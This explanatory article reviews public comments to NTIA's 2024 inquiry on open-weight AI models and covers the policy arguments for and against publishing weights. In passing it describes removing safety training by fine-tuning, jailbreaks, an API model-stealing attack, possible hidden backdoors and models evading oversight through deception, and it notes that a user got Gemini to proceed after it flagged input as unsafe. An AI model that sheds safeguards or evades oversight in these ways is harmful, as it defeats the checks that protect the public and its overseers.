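# Public comments on open-weight AI models in the NTIA inquiry of 2024

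## What NTIA asked and why

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, held a public inquiry into open-weight artificial intelligence models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. NTIA asked about the benefits and harms of publishing weights, and whether the government should restrict the practice for the most powerful models. It received 332 comments. In July 2024 it advised the President to monitor such models but not to restrict them for now. According to Fortune (2024), NTIA's report was the US government's first on a dispute that had already divided the industry, with companies such as OpenAI favoring closed models and others such as Meta favoring open ones.

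### Model weights and what happens when they are published

A model like the one behind ChatGPT calculates an output from an input, such as a typed question, and the weights are the numbers used in that calculation. When NTIA (2024) announced the inquiry, it explained that during training an algorithm processes large amounts of data and adjusts the weights until the model's behavior fits the developer's goals. Training is the expensive part of making a model, and anyone with the finished weights can skip it.

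The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer can therefore see what users ask for, refuse some requests, and cut off a customer. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the inquiry, describes several ways in which publishing the weights changes this arrangement.

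Anyone can adapt an open-weight model. The usual method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on new data, such as text in a language missing from the original data. Users can also adapt a model without new data, by storing the weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine, or by merging several models into one. All of these methods take far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to grow.

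Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change its safeguards. If the developer trained the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, a user can train the refusals away and pass the altered copy on. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, either with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaking") or by fine-tuning through an API, if the developer allows it. But the developer of a closed model can screen the data that customers send and add its own safety training. NTIA found that such countermeasures do not reliably work on models whose weights are public.

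Users can also run an open-weight model on their own machines or rented ones, so a hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential records to the developer. For the same reason, the developer cannot see what people do with the model or stop them.

Finally, release is effectively permanent. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who already have them can still share them by other routes. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. But NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, so legal demands to take a model down may have more effect on them than on small models scattered across private computers.

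### Degrees of openness

Besides the weights, a developer can publish the training code, the training data, and documentation of how the model was built and tested. A developer can also give the weights only to vetted researchers, which is an example of structured access, or release a model in stages so that problems have time to appear. Many developers attach licenses that forbid certain uses, although such licenses are hard to enforce. A model can also be open at one stage and closed at another, as when a company builds a closed consumer product on an open base model.

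"Open source" is a troublesome label for open-weight models. In software it has a fairly settled meaning: anyone may inspect the code, run it for any purpose, change it and pass it on. Weights published without the training code or data, or under a license that restricts use, do not meet that definition. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*, Alan Davidson (2023), then head of NTIA, put the phrase in air quotes and said that being more precise was part of the "collective homework."

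The distinction affects how one weighs benefits against risks. Two researchers made this point at the inquiry's public launch, transcribed in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process on Widely Available AI Foundation Model* (2024). Elizabeth Seger, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that many of the feared harms become possible with the weights alone, while many of the benefits require more. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that researchers also need the code and the data set to study a model's biases or verify what data went into it. If they are right, a developer who releases only the weights creates most of the risk but only part of the benefit.

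### Executive Order 14110

The inquiry began with an instruction in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.6 concerned powerful models with "widely available" weights. Biden acknowledged there that publishing weights can greatly help innovation, but he also warned of serious security dangers, for example that users might remove a model's safeguards.

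President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult companies, academics, civil society and others about open-weight models, and to send him a report with policy and regulatory recommendations based on their input. The Secretary was to act through the head of NTIA and consult the Secretary of State. The consultation had to cover the risks of people fine-tuning the models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research (including AI safety research), and possible voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing these risks and benefits.

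The order applied to "dual-use foundation models." Dual-use technology is technology that serves both ordinary and dangerous ends, and a foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. Under section 3(k) of the order, a model belongs to this class if it

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (that is, without people labeling the data for it);
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters, which for present purposes are the weights;
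- is applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs at a high level, or could do so after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The text gives three examples of such dangers. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or concealment. Because these are only examples, the class could also include models that are dangerous in other ways. A model stays in the class even if its developer has added safeguards, which makes sense for open weights in particular because users can remove the safeguards.

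NTIA knew the definition had weak points. It took "tens of billions" of parameters to mean at least 10 billion, but many capable open-weight models were smaller than that, and better design and training were allowing small models to match older, larger ones. NTIA listed this among the limitations of its report. Biden had also left "widely available" undefined, as Kevin Li of NTIA pointed out at the launch. A model on a public website clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a model that a few thousand license-holders can download does.

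Section 4.2 of Biden's order required companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to report to the government on their training plans, who held the model weights and how the companies protected them. Until officials settled on better criteria, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Section 4.6, which asked for advice, placed no duty on anyone who published weights. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

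### What NTIA could and could not do

NTIA's role in this matter was advisory. Under Title 47 of the U.S. Code, it is the President's principal adviser on telecommunications policy and can study and make recommendations on the convergence of computing and communications. Its power to issue binding decisions chiefly covers the radio frequencies that federal stations use, and none of its statutory functions would have let it forbid a company to publish a model. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that NTIA had no regulatory authority but that its report might help lawmakers decide where to set limits.

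NTIA published a request for comment, which contained questions and no draft regulation, and the answers informed a nonbinding report. A proposed rule, by contrast, contains the text of a regulation that an agency intends to make binding, and the agency must consider the public's comments before doing so.

Davidson gave two reasons for holding the inquiry. One was fear of misuse. He quoted a venture capitalist's argument about AI models that "You don't open source the Manhattan Project," and although he thought this might be extreme, he took the underlying worry seriously. The other was fear that competition and experimentation could suffer if a handful of companies controlled access to the most important models. He told Axios, in *Biden team wades into open source AI controversy* (2023), that NTIA was "not trying to prejudge it one way or the other."

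The launch panel showed that the question was hard to settle with the evidence available then, because the panelists were arguing partly about models that did not yet exist. One speaker recalled the 1990s, when critics called open-source software insecure and even socialist; most websites now run on it. Seger accepted much of this and agreed that the models of 2023 added little to what people could find with Google, but she was concerned about later models. She also doubted that the comparison with software would hold, because a flaw in an AI model may be as easy to find as a bug in a program but much harder to fix.

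### Timetable

NTIA opened the inquiry on December 13, 2023, at an event hosted by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit that works on civil liberties and technology. That day, NTIA (2023) promised a formal request for comment early in 2024. It announced the request on February 21 and published the official notice in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26, giving the public 30 days, until March 27, to comment.

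Six days before the comment deadline, Davidson (2024) spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. In the talk, *National Security and Open Weight Models*, Davidson asked for more input on the international side of the question and conceded that the deadline was tight. The President's 270-day deadline for the report fell on July 26, and NTIA (2024) published it on July 30. The agency therefore had about four months to read the comments and write its recommendations.

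### The questions

The notice contained nine numbered questions, or 52 if one counts the sub-questions. In outline, NTIA asked:

1. what "open" and "widely available" should mean, and how soon open models catch up with closed ones;
2. what risks come from publishing weights, compared with keeping them private;
3. what benefits publication brings for competition, research, safety, equity and national security;
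4. whether releasing other components along with the weights changes the risks or benefits;
5. which technical measures, such as evaluations, safeguards and secure storage, could help to manage them;
6. how licenses, competition and the history of open-source software bear on the matter;
7. which voluntary, domestic and international mechanisms could govern open models, and who should lead;
8. how to make decisions that will remain useful as the technology changes;
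9. what else the agency should consider.

The seventh question was the longest, with 12 of the 52 parts, compared with nine for the question on risks and six for the one on benefits. In it, NTIA asked, among other things, whether hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub should carry models that fail to meet safety standards, and who should set those standards.

A few of the sub-questions turned out to matter more than the rest. In question 1b, NTIA asked whether anyone could estimate the time between the appearance of a closed model and an open one with similar performance. The longer this lag, the more time officials have to study a dangerous capability in a closed model before the public can download a model that has it. In a follow-up to question 2d, on security threats, NTIA asked, "How do these risks compare to those associated with closed models?" It then asked for the same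 comparison with other software and information resources. Both follow-ups concerned what researchers call marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what already exists.

Other questions concerned whether a restriction could work. In 5d, the agency asked whether there was any way to regain control of weights already in circulation, at what cost and how reliably. If there is none, a restriction has to come before release, when there is the least evidence of harm. Question 7a was about measures that could "reliably prevent wide availability" of a model's weights. The most direct question was 7d, on what role the government should take in "supporting or restricting the availability of foundation model weights," which left room for subsidy as well as prohibition.

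NTIA also set terms that limit what readers can learn from the comments. Commenters could choose which questions to answer, so the docket (the public file, NTIA-2023-0009) is not a survey, and a commenter's silence on a point does not indicate a position. The agency asked people to leave out confidential and proprietary information because it would generally post every comment online unchanged. A developer with unpublished test results on a dangerous capability could not describe them in the docket without making them public.

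## Who answered the request

On April 5, 2024, nine days after the deadline, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments. Susan Ariel Aaronson, who studies AI governance at George Washington University, counted 326 after removing duplicates. Her paper *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025) examines who commented and what NTIA did with their comments.

A third figure, 362 comments, appears in *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* by the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. The Initiative does not explain the figure. It may be a typing error, since it differs from NTIA's count by one digit.

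### Individuals and organizations

Aaronson's team listed all respondents and grouped them by how they described themselves, either in the comment or on a web page about them.

| Type of commenter | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, university research groups and research institutions | 25 | 8% |
| Nonprofits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business and trade associations | 9 | 3% |
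| Other | 4 | 1% |

Organizations filed 81 of the 326 comments (25%), or 85 (26%) if the four "others" count as organizations. Individuals filed about three-quarters of the comments, although most of the detailed argument came from organizations.

These groups are based on who the commenters were rather than what they wanted, because Aaronson was studying the consultation more than the content of the comments. It can also be hard to tell whether a comment came from an individual or an organization. For example, Caleb Withers wrote *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) as an expert at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. NTIA cites both a comment by Withers and one by the think tank in its endnotes, and these may be the same document.

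The number of comments also does not equal the number of independent commenters. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for American Progress and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights filed one comment together. The Open Source Initiative signed a joint letter drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and then sent its own, and Mozilla and CDT also filed individually. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, filed separate comments.

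The comments varied widely in substance. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote at least 40 pages, while a few individuals sent vague remarks, tweets or artwork. According to Aaronson, most commenters focused on one or two of the 52 questions. Databricks, which sells data and AI services, was among the few that answered all of them.

Eighty-one individuals withheld their names, accounting for 34% of the comments from individuals and 25% of all comments. Aaronson considered this share extremely large because most people in her earlier work on public consultations had identified themselves. Some of the 81 gave initials, a first name or an occupation, such as artist, systems engineer, high school teacher or employee of an AI company. Many of them strongly supported open-source AI.

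Readers of the docket cannot check these descriptions or tell whether one person sent several differently worded comments, which removing duplicates would not catch. Aaronson cites a 2019 warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that unclear agency practices could mislead the public about who had commented or how many people had. She reports no sign that anyone flooded this docket, and people have ordinary reasons to comment anonymously, such as working for an employer with a position on the question.

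### The organized filers

The organizations ranged from some of the largest technology companies to small advocacy groups. Academics often filed through an institution. *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presents the views of Stanford scholars. *CCC Responds to the NTIA's Request for Information* (Gill, 2024) describes a filing by computer scientists and other researchers through the Computing Community Consortium (CCC). The Center for AI Policy, one of the commenters that wanted limits, asked the government in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

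The main filers fall roughly into six camps:

| Camp | Main filers | Broad position |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source groups and smaller developers | Open Source Initiative, Mozilla, EleutherAI, Wikimedia Foundation, Hugging Face, GitHub, Stability AI, Databricks | Keep weights free to publish |
| Frontier developers | Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Accept open models, with differing emphasis on risk |
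| Safety and security groups | Center for AI Policy, Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Test the most capable models, and restrict some if necessary |
| Academics | Stanford and Princeton researchers, CCC, AI Policy and Governance Working Group | Mostly: measure the added risk first |
| Trade associations | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, BSA (The Software Alliance), Information Technology Industry Council, National Association of Manufacturers | Base any rules on evidence of risk |
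| Civil rights and consumer groups | ACLU, Center for Democracy & Technology, Electronic Privacy Information Center, Public Knowledge | Openness can help competition and outside scrutiny, but people need protection from harm |

Some filers are hard to classify. The research organization RAND told NTIA that open weights could reduce market concentration and aid safety research. It also described structured access as a way to get many of the same benefits with less risk.

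Published selections of the comments can be lopsided, which makes them a poor basis for estimating the balance of the docket. The Open Source Initiative, an advocacy group free to choose the responses it found compelling, summarized 31 filings besides its own, 19 from nonprofits and 12 from companies. Nearly all of them emphasized the benefits of openness. The summary left out the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute, two of the more cautious filers.

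### How many commenters favored openness

Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, tried to estimate that balance in *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He put all 332 comments, more than half a million words, into a single prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model that could take in about 750,000 words at once. Gemini at first flagged the comments as unsafe, but Ball got it to work. The exercise took about an hour, most of it spent gathering the files.

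Ball also gave the comments to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, in parts because it could handle only about 150,000 words at a time. Both models estimated that roughly 80% of the comments were broadly in favor of open-source AI. Ball had not checked the estimates by hand, and his own impression was that the split was closer to 70–30. He suggested ambiguous comments might account for the difference.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figure. Ball didn't publish how either model classified each comment, so nobody can check for mistakes, and he didn't define "broadly in favor." A model that reads hundreds of documents in one prompt and then gives a percentage may not have counted anything. The two models' agreement adds little support because both were answering the same loosely defined question. Ball was also not neutral, since he had filed a comment himself and argued for openness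 in the same post, though to his credit his own estimate was lower than the models'.

A more reliable method would be to write down the categories first, classify each comment separately, and have people check a sample. It would also include a middle category. Ball reported that many supporters thought the most advanced models should be closed at first, with those models or similar ones becoming open after a delay. He counted these commenters as supporters, but a reader interested in immediate release of the most powerful models might not.

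The overall finding seems reliable because Aaronson reached the same conclusion in her own review. She found that most commenters, especially individuals, supported open-source systems, although many also described risks.

Her counts allow a rough check on where the support came from. If 70% of her 326 comments were favorable, about 228 were. Even if all 85 organizations were among them, the other 143 must have come from individuals, which is 59% of the individuals who wrote. If 80% were favorable, the share of individuals rises to at least 73%. So if either estimate is roughly right, most of the individuals who commented favored openness.

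Ball found that the organizations in favor of banning or severely restricting open models were almost all nonprofits concerned with AI safety. Organizations across the political spectrum supported openness, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the ACLU.

### Who was missing

Aaronson found that most commenters had a direct stake in the matter, for example as computer scientists, engineers, artists or teachers. Very few wrote as consumers or as people whom AI might affect less directly. She considers this typical of democracies and cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that citizens spend their limited time on the few issues they care about most. A restriction would immediately affect a start-up with a product built on an open-weight model, while someone who might one day be harmed by the misuse of such a model has no way of knowing it and so has little reason to write to NTIA.

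Organizations sometimes speak for people harmed by open models. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, told NTIA that offenders were already using these models to make abusive images of children. But this can happen only when a harm is visible enough for an organization to have formed around it.

To comment, people also had to know about the inquiry. Aaronson found only two organizations that had helped NTIA publicize it, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, both in Washington. She found no evidence of round tables or other efforts to reach a wider public, but acknowledged that NTIA might have done more than it listed on its website. NTIA reported two public events and extensive outreach to interested parties.

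The 30-day comment period may have kept some organizations from responding or made their answers less detailed. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comment, Richards (2024) complained that the period was too short. Small groups that missed the deadline would not appear in the docket, even to make the same complaint.

Aaronson identified only four individuals from outside the United States, although people all over the world can download American open-weight models. The true number may be higher, since some anonymous commenters could also have been abroad.

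NTIA drew on the 332 comments and also cited a response from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. The response was dated May 2024, after the deadline and after NTIA had announced the comment total.

### The docket and public opinion

A poll taken six months before the inquiry found the opposite balance of opinion from the docket. YouGov conducted it for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) from September 2 to 6, 2023. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% of voters opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. According to Aaronson, the remaining 30% did not know. She gives the sample as 1,128 people, while AIPI gives 1,118.

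About two-thirds of poll respondents with an opinion were against. Ball's estimates for the docket were 70% to 80% in favor. The poll's margin of error was 3.2 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain a gap this large.

Self-selection probably explains much of the difference. YouGov polled people who had not sought out the question, while commenters had to learn of the inquiry, care about it, and spend time writing. People without a view rarely write to a federal agency, so the docket contains almost nothing comparable to the 30% of voters who said they did not know. The share of comments in favor is therefore not an estimate of public support. This does not weaken the commenters' arguments, since someone who works with open models may know far more about them than the average voter.

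In the poll, YouGov first told respondents that with an open-source model "the code that created the model is public," so anyone can use and alter it, but did not mention weights. AIPI acknowledged this and said that most people would not know the term "weights," so it had given up some precision to make the question easier to understand.

Respondents then read that supporters believe open-sourcing powerful models democratizes AI and spreads its power and benefits beyond a few entities. They also read that opponents believe the models are becoming dangerous and that bad actors could use them to build biological weapons or spread propaganda. A biological weapon is easier to picture than a broader distribution of power. The question also left out several of the main arguments in the docket, such as the value of open models for research and privacy, and whether they add much to the dangers of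 closed models and search engines. These choices probably raised the share of opponents, but measuring the effect would require asking a similar sample a differently worded question.

The poll and the inquiry also differed slightly in subject, since YouGov asked whether "we" should open-source powerful models, while NTIA asked what the government should do about the publication of weights. A voter could think companies ought to keep their most powerful models closed and still not want a law that forces them to. Likewise, commenters who wanted a delay before the most advanced models became open would count as supporters in Ball's tally, but some might have answered "no" to YouGov.

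AIPI commissioned another poll, of 1,040 Americans, in late June 2024, after the docket had closed. TIME reported that the results again suggested broad skepticism about open-source AI. The poll was not an independent check on the first, since AIPI commissioned both and is, by TIME's description, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. One result is relevant to open weights, although it does not mention "open source". It found that 63% of voters thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14% disagreed. A developer who puts weights on a public website has little means of keeping them from users in China, but it is unclear how many respondents had that in mind.

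## Open-source groups and smaller developers: keep weights free to publish

Two days before the comment deadline, 23 organizations and 24 academics sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a letter defending open models. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, and the Center for Democracy & Technology drafted the letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). It comes closest to a common position among the commenters who wanted weights to stay free to publish.

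The signatories included the Open Source Initiative; EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that trains and publishes language models; Engine, which speaks for start-ups; the consumer group Public Knowledge; and the Open Technology Institute, a program at the think tank New America. They ranged politically from the digital rights group Fight for the Future to the free-market R Street Institute.

### The joint letter

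The signatories agreed that open models bring large benefits, which policy should sustain. They also agreed that officials should look at the marginal risk of open models, for example by asking whether the models make disinformation any easier to produce than Photoshop does. Where officials find a well-defined added risk, the signatories wanted a narrow response, such as enforcing civil rights law, rather than broad limits on general-purpose software.

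Much of the letter concerned export controls, which are administered not by NTIA but by another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's head, Alan Estevez, had said in December 2023 that his staff were discussing large language models. The signatories wanted the public to be able to comment before any such control was imposed. They also wanted the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to take part in the decision alongside the national security agencies. In addition, they asked for research funding for open approaches and for joint work with open-source developers on standards for testing and releasing models.

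The signatories accepted that openness can make some risks worse, and they did not ask for an unconditional right to publish. They objected mainly to "heavy-handed approaches." Mozilla (2024) was blunter when it announced the letter, warning that ill-conceived interventions could endanger American leadership in AI. A group this varied could only agree on general principles, so the detailed arguments are in the members' own filings and in those of several companies.

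### Cost and competition

The economic argument for publishing weights is that few start-ups can afford to train their own models. Stability AI (2024), which develops the Stable Diffusion image generators, put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $100 million in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It put the cost of a new 70-billion-parameter language model at nearly $5 million on rented computers, which is still more than most start-ups can afford. With published weights, a start-up can spend its money on adapting a model instead. More firms can then enter the market, and sellers of closed models have to compete with them on price.

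The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, cited its own use of an open model in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (Chilson and Whitehair, 2024). It was building tools on Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B because it could run more experiments per donated dollar. It also did not want to depend on an AI company, since it takes positions on AI policy that such companies might dislike.

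Stability AI supplied the most data. It counted the adapted versions of open models that outside developers had posted on Hugging Face by February 2024, and found 12,132 variants of Meta's Llama models by 4,560 developers. The counts are good evidence that people build on open weights when they can, but weaker evidence about the powerful models in NTIA's inquiry. More than half of the variants in the company's table, and about 90% of the downloads, belonged to BERT, a family of Google models that people use mostly to classify and analyze text. A rule limited to the most capable models would not affect BERT.

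Open weights can create only limited competition. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, favored open models but cited research by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker on where market power lies. Open models may increase competition in some parts of the industry, but a few companies still dominate computing services and specialized chips. Start-ups also depend on a developer's willingness to publish, which can change. Withers noted that Mistral had released the weights of its earlier flagship models but kept its newest, Mistral Large, closed.

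*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a more recent statement from NVIDIA, also makes the argument about cost. It recommends open models so that start-ups, universities and public institutions do not have to pay frontier-model prices for every task. NVIDIA has an interest in this because it sells the chips they would use to run the models.

### Outside scrutiny and safety research

Hugging Face (2024) made the most detailed case that open weights help research. A researcher who tests a closed model through an API sees only its answers. The provider may update the model or rewrite the questions before the model receives them, so the researcher can't be sure what produced a result, and others may be unable to repeat the test. A researcher with the weights can keep the model fixed, inspect its internal calculations and alter it.

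Some tests need this kind of access. To measure how much energy a model uses, for instance, researchers have to run it on hardware they control. Access also makes other tests cheaper. Hugging Face staff used open models to develop ways of measuring bias in image generators, then applied those methods to commercial models. The company also argued that developers may understate the faults of a product they are selling, sometimes without meaning to, while outsiders can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission.

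The evidence that open weights have made AI safer was uneven. GitHub (2024), which runs the largest platform for sharing software code, wrote that researchers credit open models with advances in safety and in interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. It cited a post on X and a blog post. Hugging Face gave a more concrete example, in which researchers used Meta's Llama 2 to develop a technique for "stealing" the last layer of a closed model through its API. Their work exposed the weakness before attackers could exploit it on a large scale.

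Attackers can learn from open models too. Hugging Face noted that some attacks work on both open and closed models, and took this as a reason to study the limits of safety techniques. But an attacker can also practice on an open model before attacking a closed one. Withers observed that access to weights seems to help people discover particularly strong attacks, though customers could use the same knowledge to ask whether a developer has guarded against them.

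Some of this research can be done without publishing the weights. Hugging Face itself recommended "gating," a form of structured access in which an organization, preferably independent, approves specific projects. It argued that the variety of people with access matters more for safety than their number. Gating could therefore preserve much of the research benefit if the gatekeeper admits critics. It would be much less useful to a start-up that wants to build a product.

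### Privacy and control

Commenters also argued that open weights protect privacy, because people who run a model on their own machines need not send their data to a company that may store it, train on it or lose it in a breach. EleutherAI applied this argument to medicine, government benefits and personal finance, according to the Open Source Initiative's summary of its filing. Stability AI cited a survey in which more than a third of firms called sharing proprietary data a major obstacle to using language models. The survey came from Predibase, which sells tools for customizing open models and so had a commercial interest in the result.

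Users with their own copy of a model also decide when it changes. The provider of a closed model can update it without notice, and a product built on it may suddenly work less well. Stability AI added that once customers rely on a provider, it can raise prices or change the terms of use.

Hardware limits who can take advantage of this. Withers pointed out that running or fine-tuning the largest models isn't feasible on consumer machines. Stability AI emphasized smaller models, such as Google's Gemma-2B and its own Stable LM 2-1.6B, and wrote that they could reach nearly half of GPT-4's performance at barely a thousandth of the size. The comparison makes the small models look slightly better than they are, because it used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, on which random guessing scores about 25% and GPT-4 scored about 86%.

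Models sometimes reproduce personal information from their training data, and Hugging Face conceded that access to the weights can make this information slightly easier to extract. But it thought that using the weights was rarely the most efficient way to extract it, and that companies storing what users type posed the greater danger to privacy.

### Are model weights like open-source software?

Nearly all of these commenters appealed to the history of open-source software. The joint letter cited a review of 1,067 commercial codebases, 96% of which contained open-source code. GitHub, Hugging Face and others cited a Harvard Business School study that estimated open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to the firms that use it. The study also estimated that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. Chilson and Whitehair concluded that NTIA should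 start by presuming that the benefits of open weights exceed the risks.

These numbers show that open-source software is very useful. Whether they apply to model weights depends on how similar weights are to software. GitHub made the most precise comparison, calling weights "akin to a compiled software library." Programmers write source code, which people can read, and compile it into a form that a computer can run. A library is a package of code for use in other programs. Like a compiled library, a trained model costs a lot to make and almost nothing to copy, and it is useful to people who could not have made it themselves.

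This is a good argument for the economic benefits of open weights. It is less helpful on security, because people find flaws in open-source software mainly by reading the source code, and compiled code is hard to read. GitHub also recommended that developers publish training code and documentation, but a developer can release weights without them.

Withers accepted that open weights offer some of the benefits of open-source software, and then set out several differences that matter for security:

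- **Who causes the harm.** With ordinary software, the usual worry is a flaw that lets an attacker harm the person running the program. With a powerful AI model, the person running it may be the attacker. Publishing source code helps people find flaws, but publishing weights makes it easier for a malicious user to remove the safeguards.
- **Readability.** People write software line by line. A model acquires its weights in training, and nobody can read them as one reads code, so it is impractical to isolate a particular "bug" or a hidden backdoor.
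- **Repair.** Like Elizabeth Seger at the inquiry's launch, Withers thought that flaws in a model were hard to fix. Nor can the developer recall the weights if a dangerous ability comes to light after release.

The first difference is the most serious, although it is not unique to AI. Security researchers publish code that demonstrates how to break into systems, and criminals can use it too. GitHub allows such dual-use code for research and education, and restricts access to it in cases of abuse. This code is a closer precedent for powerful models than Linux is. The software world has long tolerated some misuse of it because it expects defenders to gain more than attackers.

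GitHub expected openness to improve the security of AI as it does that of other software. When many people look for weaknesses in software, its maintainers hear of them sooner and release fixes, which makes it harder for governments to stockpile undisclosed flaws. GitHub thought society could become more resilient to other kinds of misuse in a similar way. But this requires something that can be repaired. A patch cannot undo the harm to the victim of a fake pornographic image, and defenses against a new pathogen take far longer to develop than a software update.

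The point about recall needs qualification, because old copies of flawed software also stay in circulation. But most people who run flawed software want the corrected version, while someone using a model to cause harm has reason to keep the old one. Poor readability reduces the benefit of open weights but doesn't remove it, and Withers listed in-depth research among their advantages. The history of open-source software supports the claims about cost and innovation much better than the claim that openness makes powerful models safe.

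### Regulating uses instead of publication

If the government should not restrict weights, it needs another way of dealing with harm. Most of this camp proposed regulating what people do with AI. Chilson and Whitehair gave the fullest version of the argument:

1. A foundation model has too many possible uses for anyone to list.
2. The harms that worried NTIA would come from particular uses.
3. A regulator who examines only the model must therefore guess at its uses, while a regulator who examines a harmful use has the facts of the case.
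4. Many such uses are already illegal. A lender who discriminates by race breaks the law whether or not an AI model made the decision.
5. The government should therefore punish and deter harmful acts and treat open and closed models alike.

They compared AI to electricity. Governments regulate power plants and transmission lines because of the dangers and economics of supplying power. They do not require power companies to prevent house fires caused by customers' careless repairs, which other rules cover.

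However, some of those other rules apply before anyone is hurt, including two of Chilson and Whitehair's own examples, licenses for electricians and industry standards. The comparison therefore supports regulating particular uses, but it doesn't show that governments can wait until harm occurs before acting. The publisher of a model's weights also can't cut off a user the way a power company can disconnect a customer. Punishment afterwards works best when the police can find the offender and the damage is limited. GitHub acknowledged that cybercriminals often live in a different country from their victims, and no penalty would make up for a successful biological attack.

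Another reason GitHub focused on applications was that few people know how to fine-tune a model for malicious purposes, while more can run one that somebody else has prepared and far more can use a finished app. It therefore wanted close scrutiny of easy-to-use services, particularly those that make deepfakes, whether they run on open or closed models. Stability AI described four layers of defense: developers can filter training data, companies that deploy models can block harmful requests, the law can punish users, and social media platforms can detect harmful content and limit its spread. A malicious user who runs a model privately avoids the deploying company's blocks and can undo some of the effect of filtering the training data.

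Sexual imagery was the hardest problem for this approach. Hugging Face called intimate images made without the subject's consent the most serious and pressing risk of new foundation models. Trivedi and Meysenburg, citing a 2023 study of models based on Stable Diffusion, wrote that open models were measurably adding to the spread of child sexual abuse material. They added that nobody had a decisive solution. Such material was already illegal, so banning the use had not been enough. For images of adults, the law had a gap. Stability AI noted that distributing intimate images without consent was not a federal crime, and asked Congress to consider legislation.

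These harms also fell largely outside NTIA's inquiry, because Stability AI's image models had between about 800 million and 8 billion parameters, below NTIA's minimum of 10 billion. Harm from such small models supports the camp's complaint that size and computing power are poor measures of danger. Trivedi and Meysenburg added that a fixed computing threshold would encourage developers to stay just below it. But the same harm also weakens any general claim that open weights add no risk, because the added harm was already visible.

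### Where the filers disagreed

Databricks took one of the firmest positions. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, it wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier," meaning for the most capable models. It proposed regulating consumer-facing and high-risk applications and placing the duties on whoever deploys the model. Databricks had a commercial interest in the question, since it announced its own large open model, DBRX, the week comments were due. DBRX reportedly cost about $10 million to train. EleutherAI also opposed restrictions, which it considered costly and of comparatively little benefit.

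GitHub left more room for new test results to change its position than Databricks did, which had judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for frontier models. GitHub wrote that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions on current kinds of models, but conceded that malicious users could do additional harm with open ones. It asked federal agencies to explain which capabilities might count against open release, and suggested that developers of a radically new kind of model consider releasing it in stages.

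Stability AI firmly opposed requiring a license before release. It estimated that one proposal, which used modest benchmark scores as its threshold, would have covered at least 250 open models. But it accepted that for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, a single theft or misuse could be unacceptable. In that case, it suggested, regulators might look at any weights that lack strong security, including those of closed models. This is hard to reconcile with publishing a model that poses such a danger, but Stability AI said the evidence that any model did so was still speculative.

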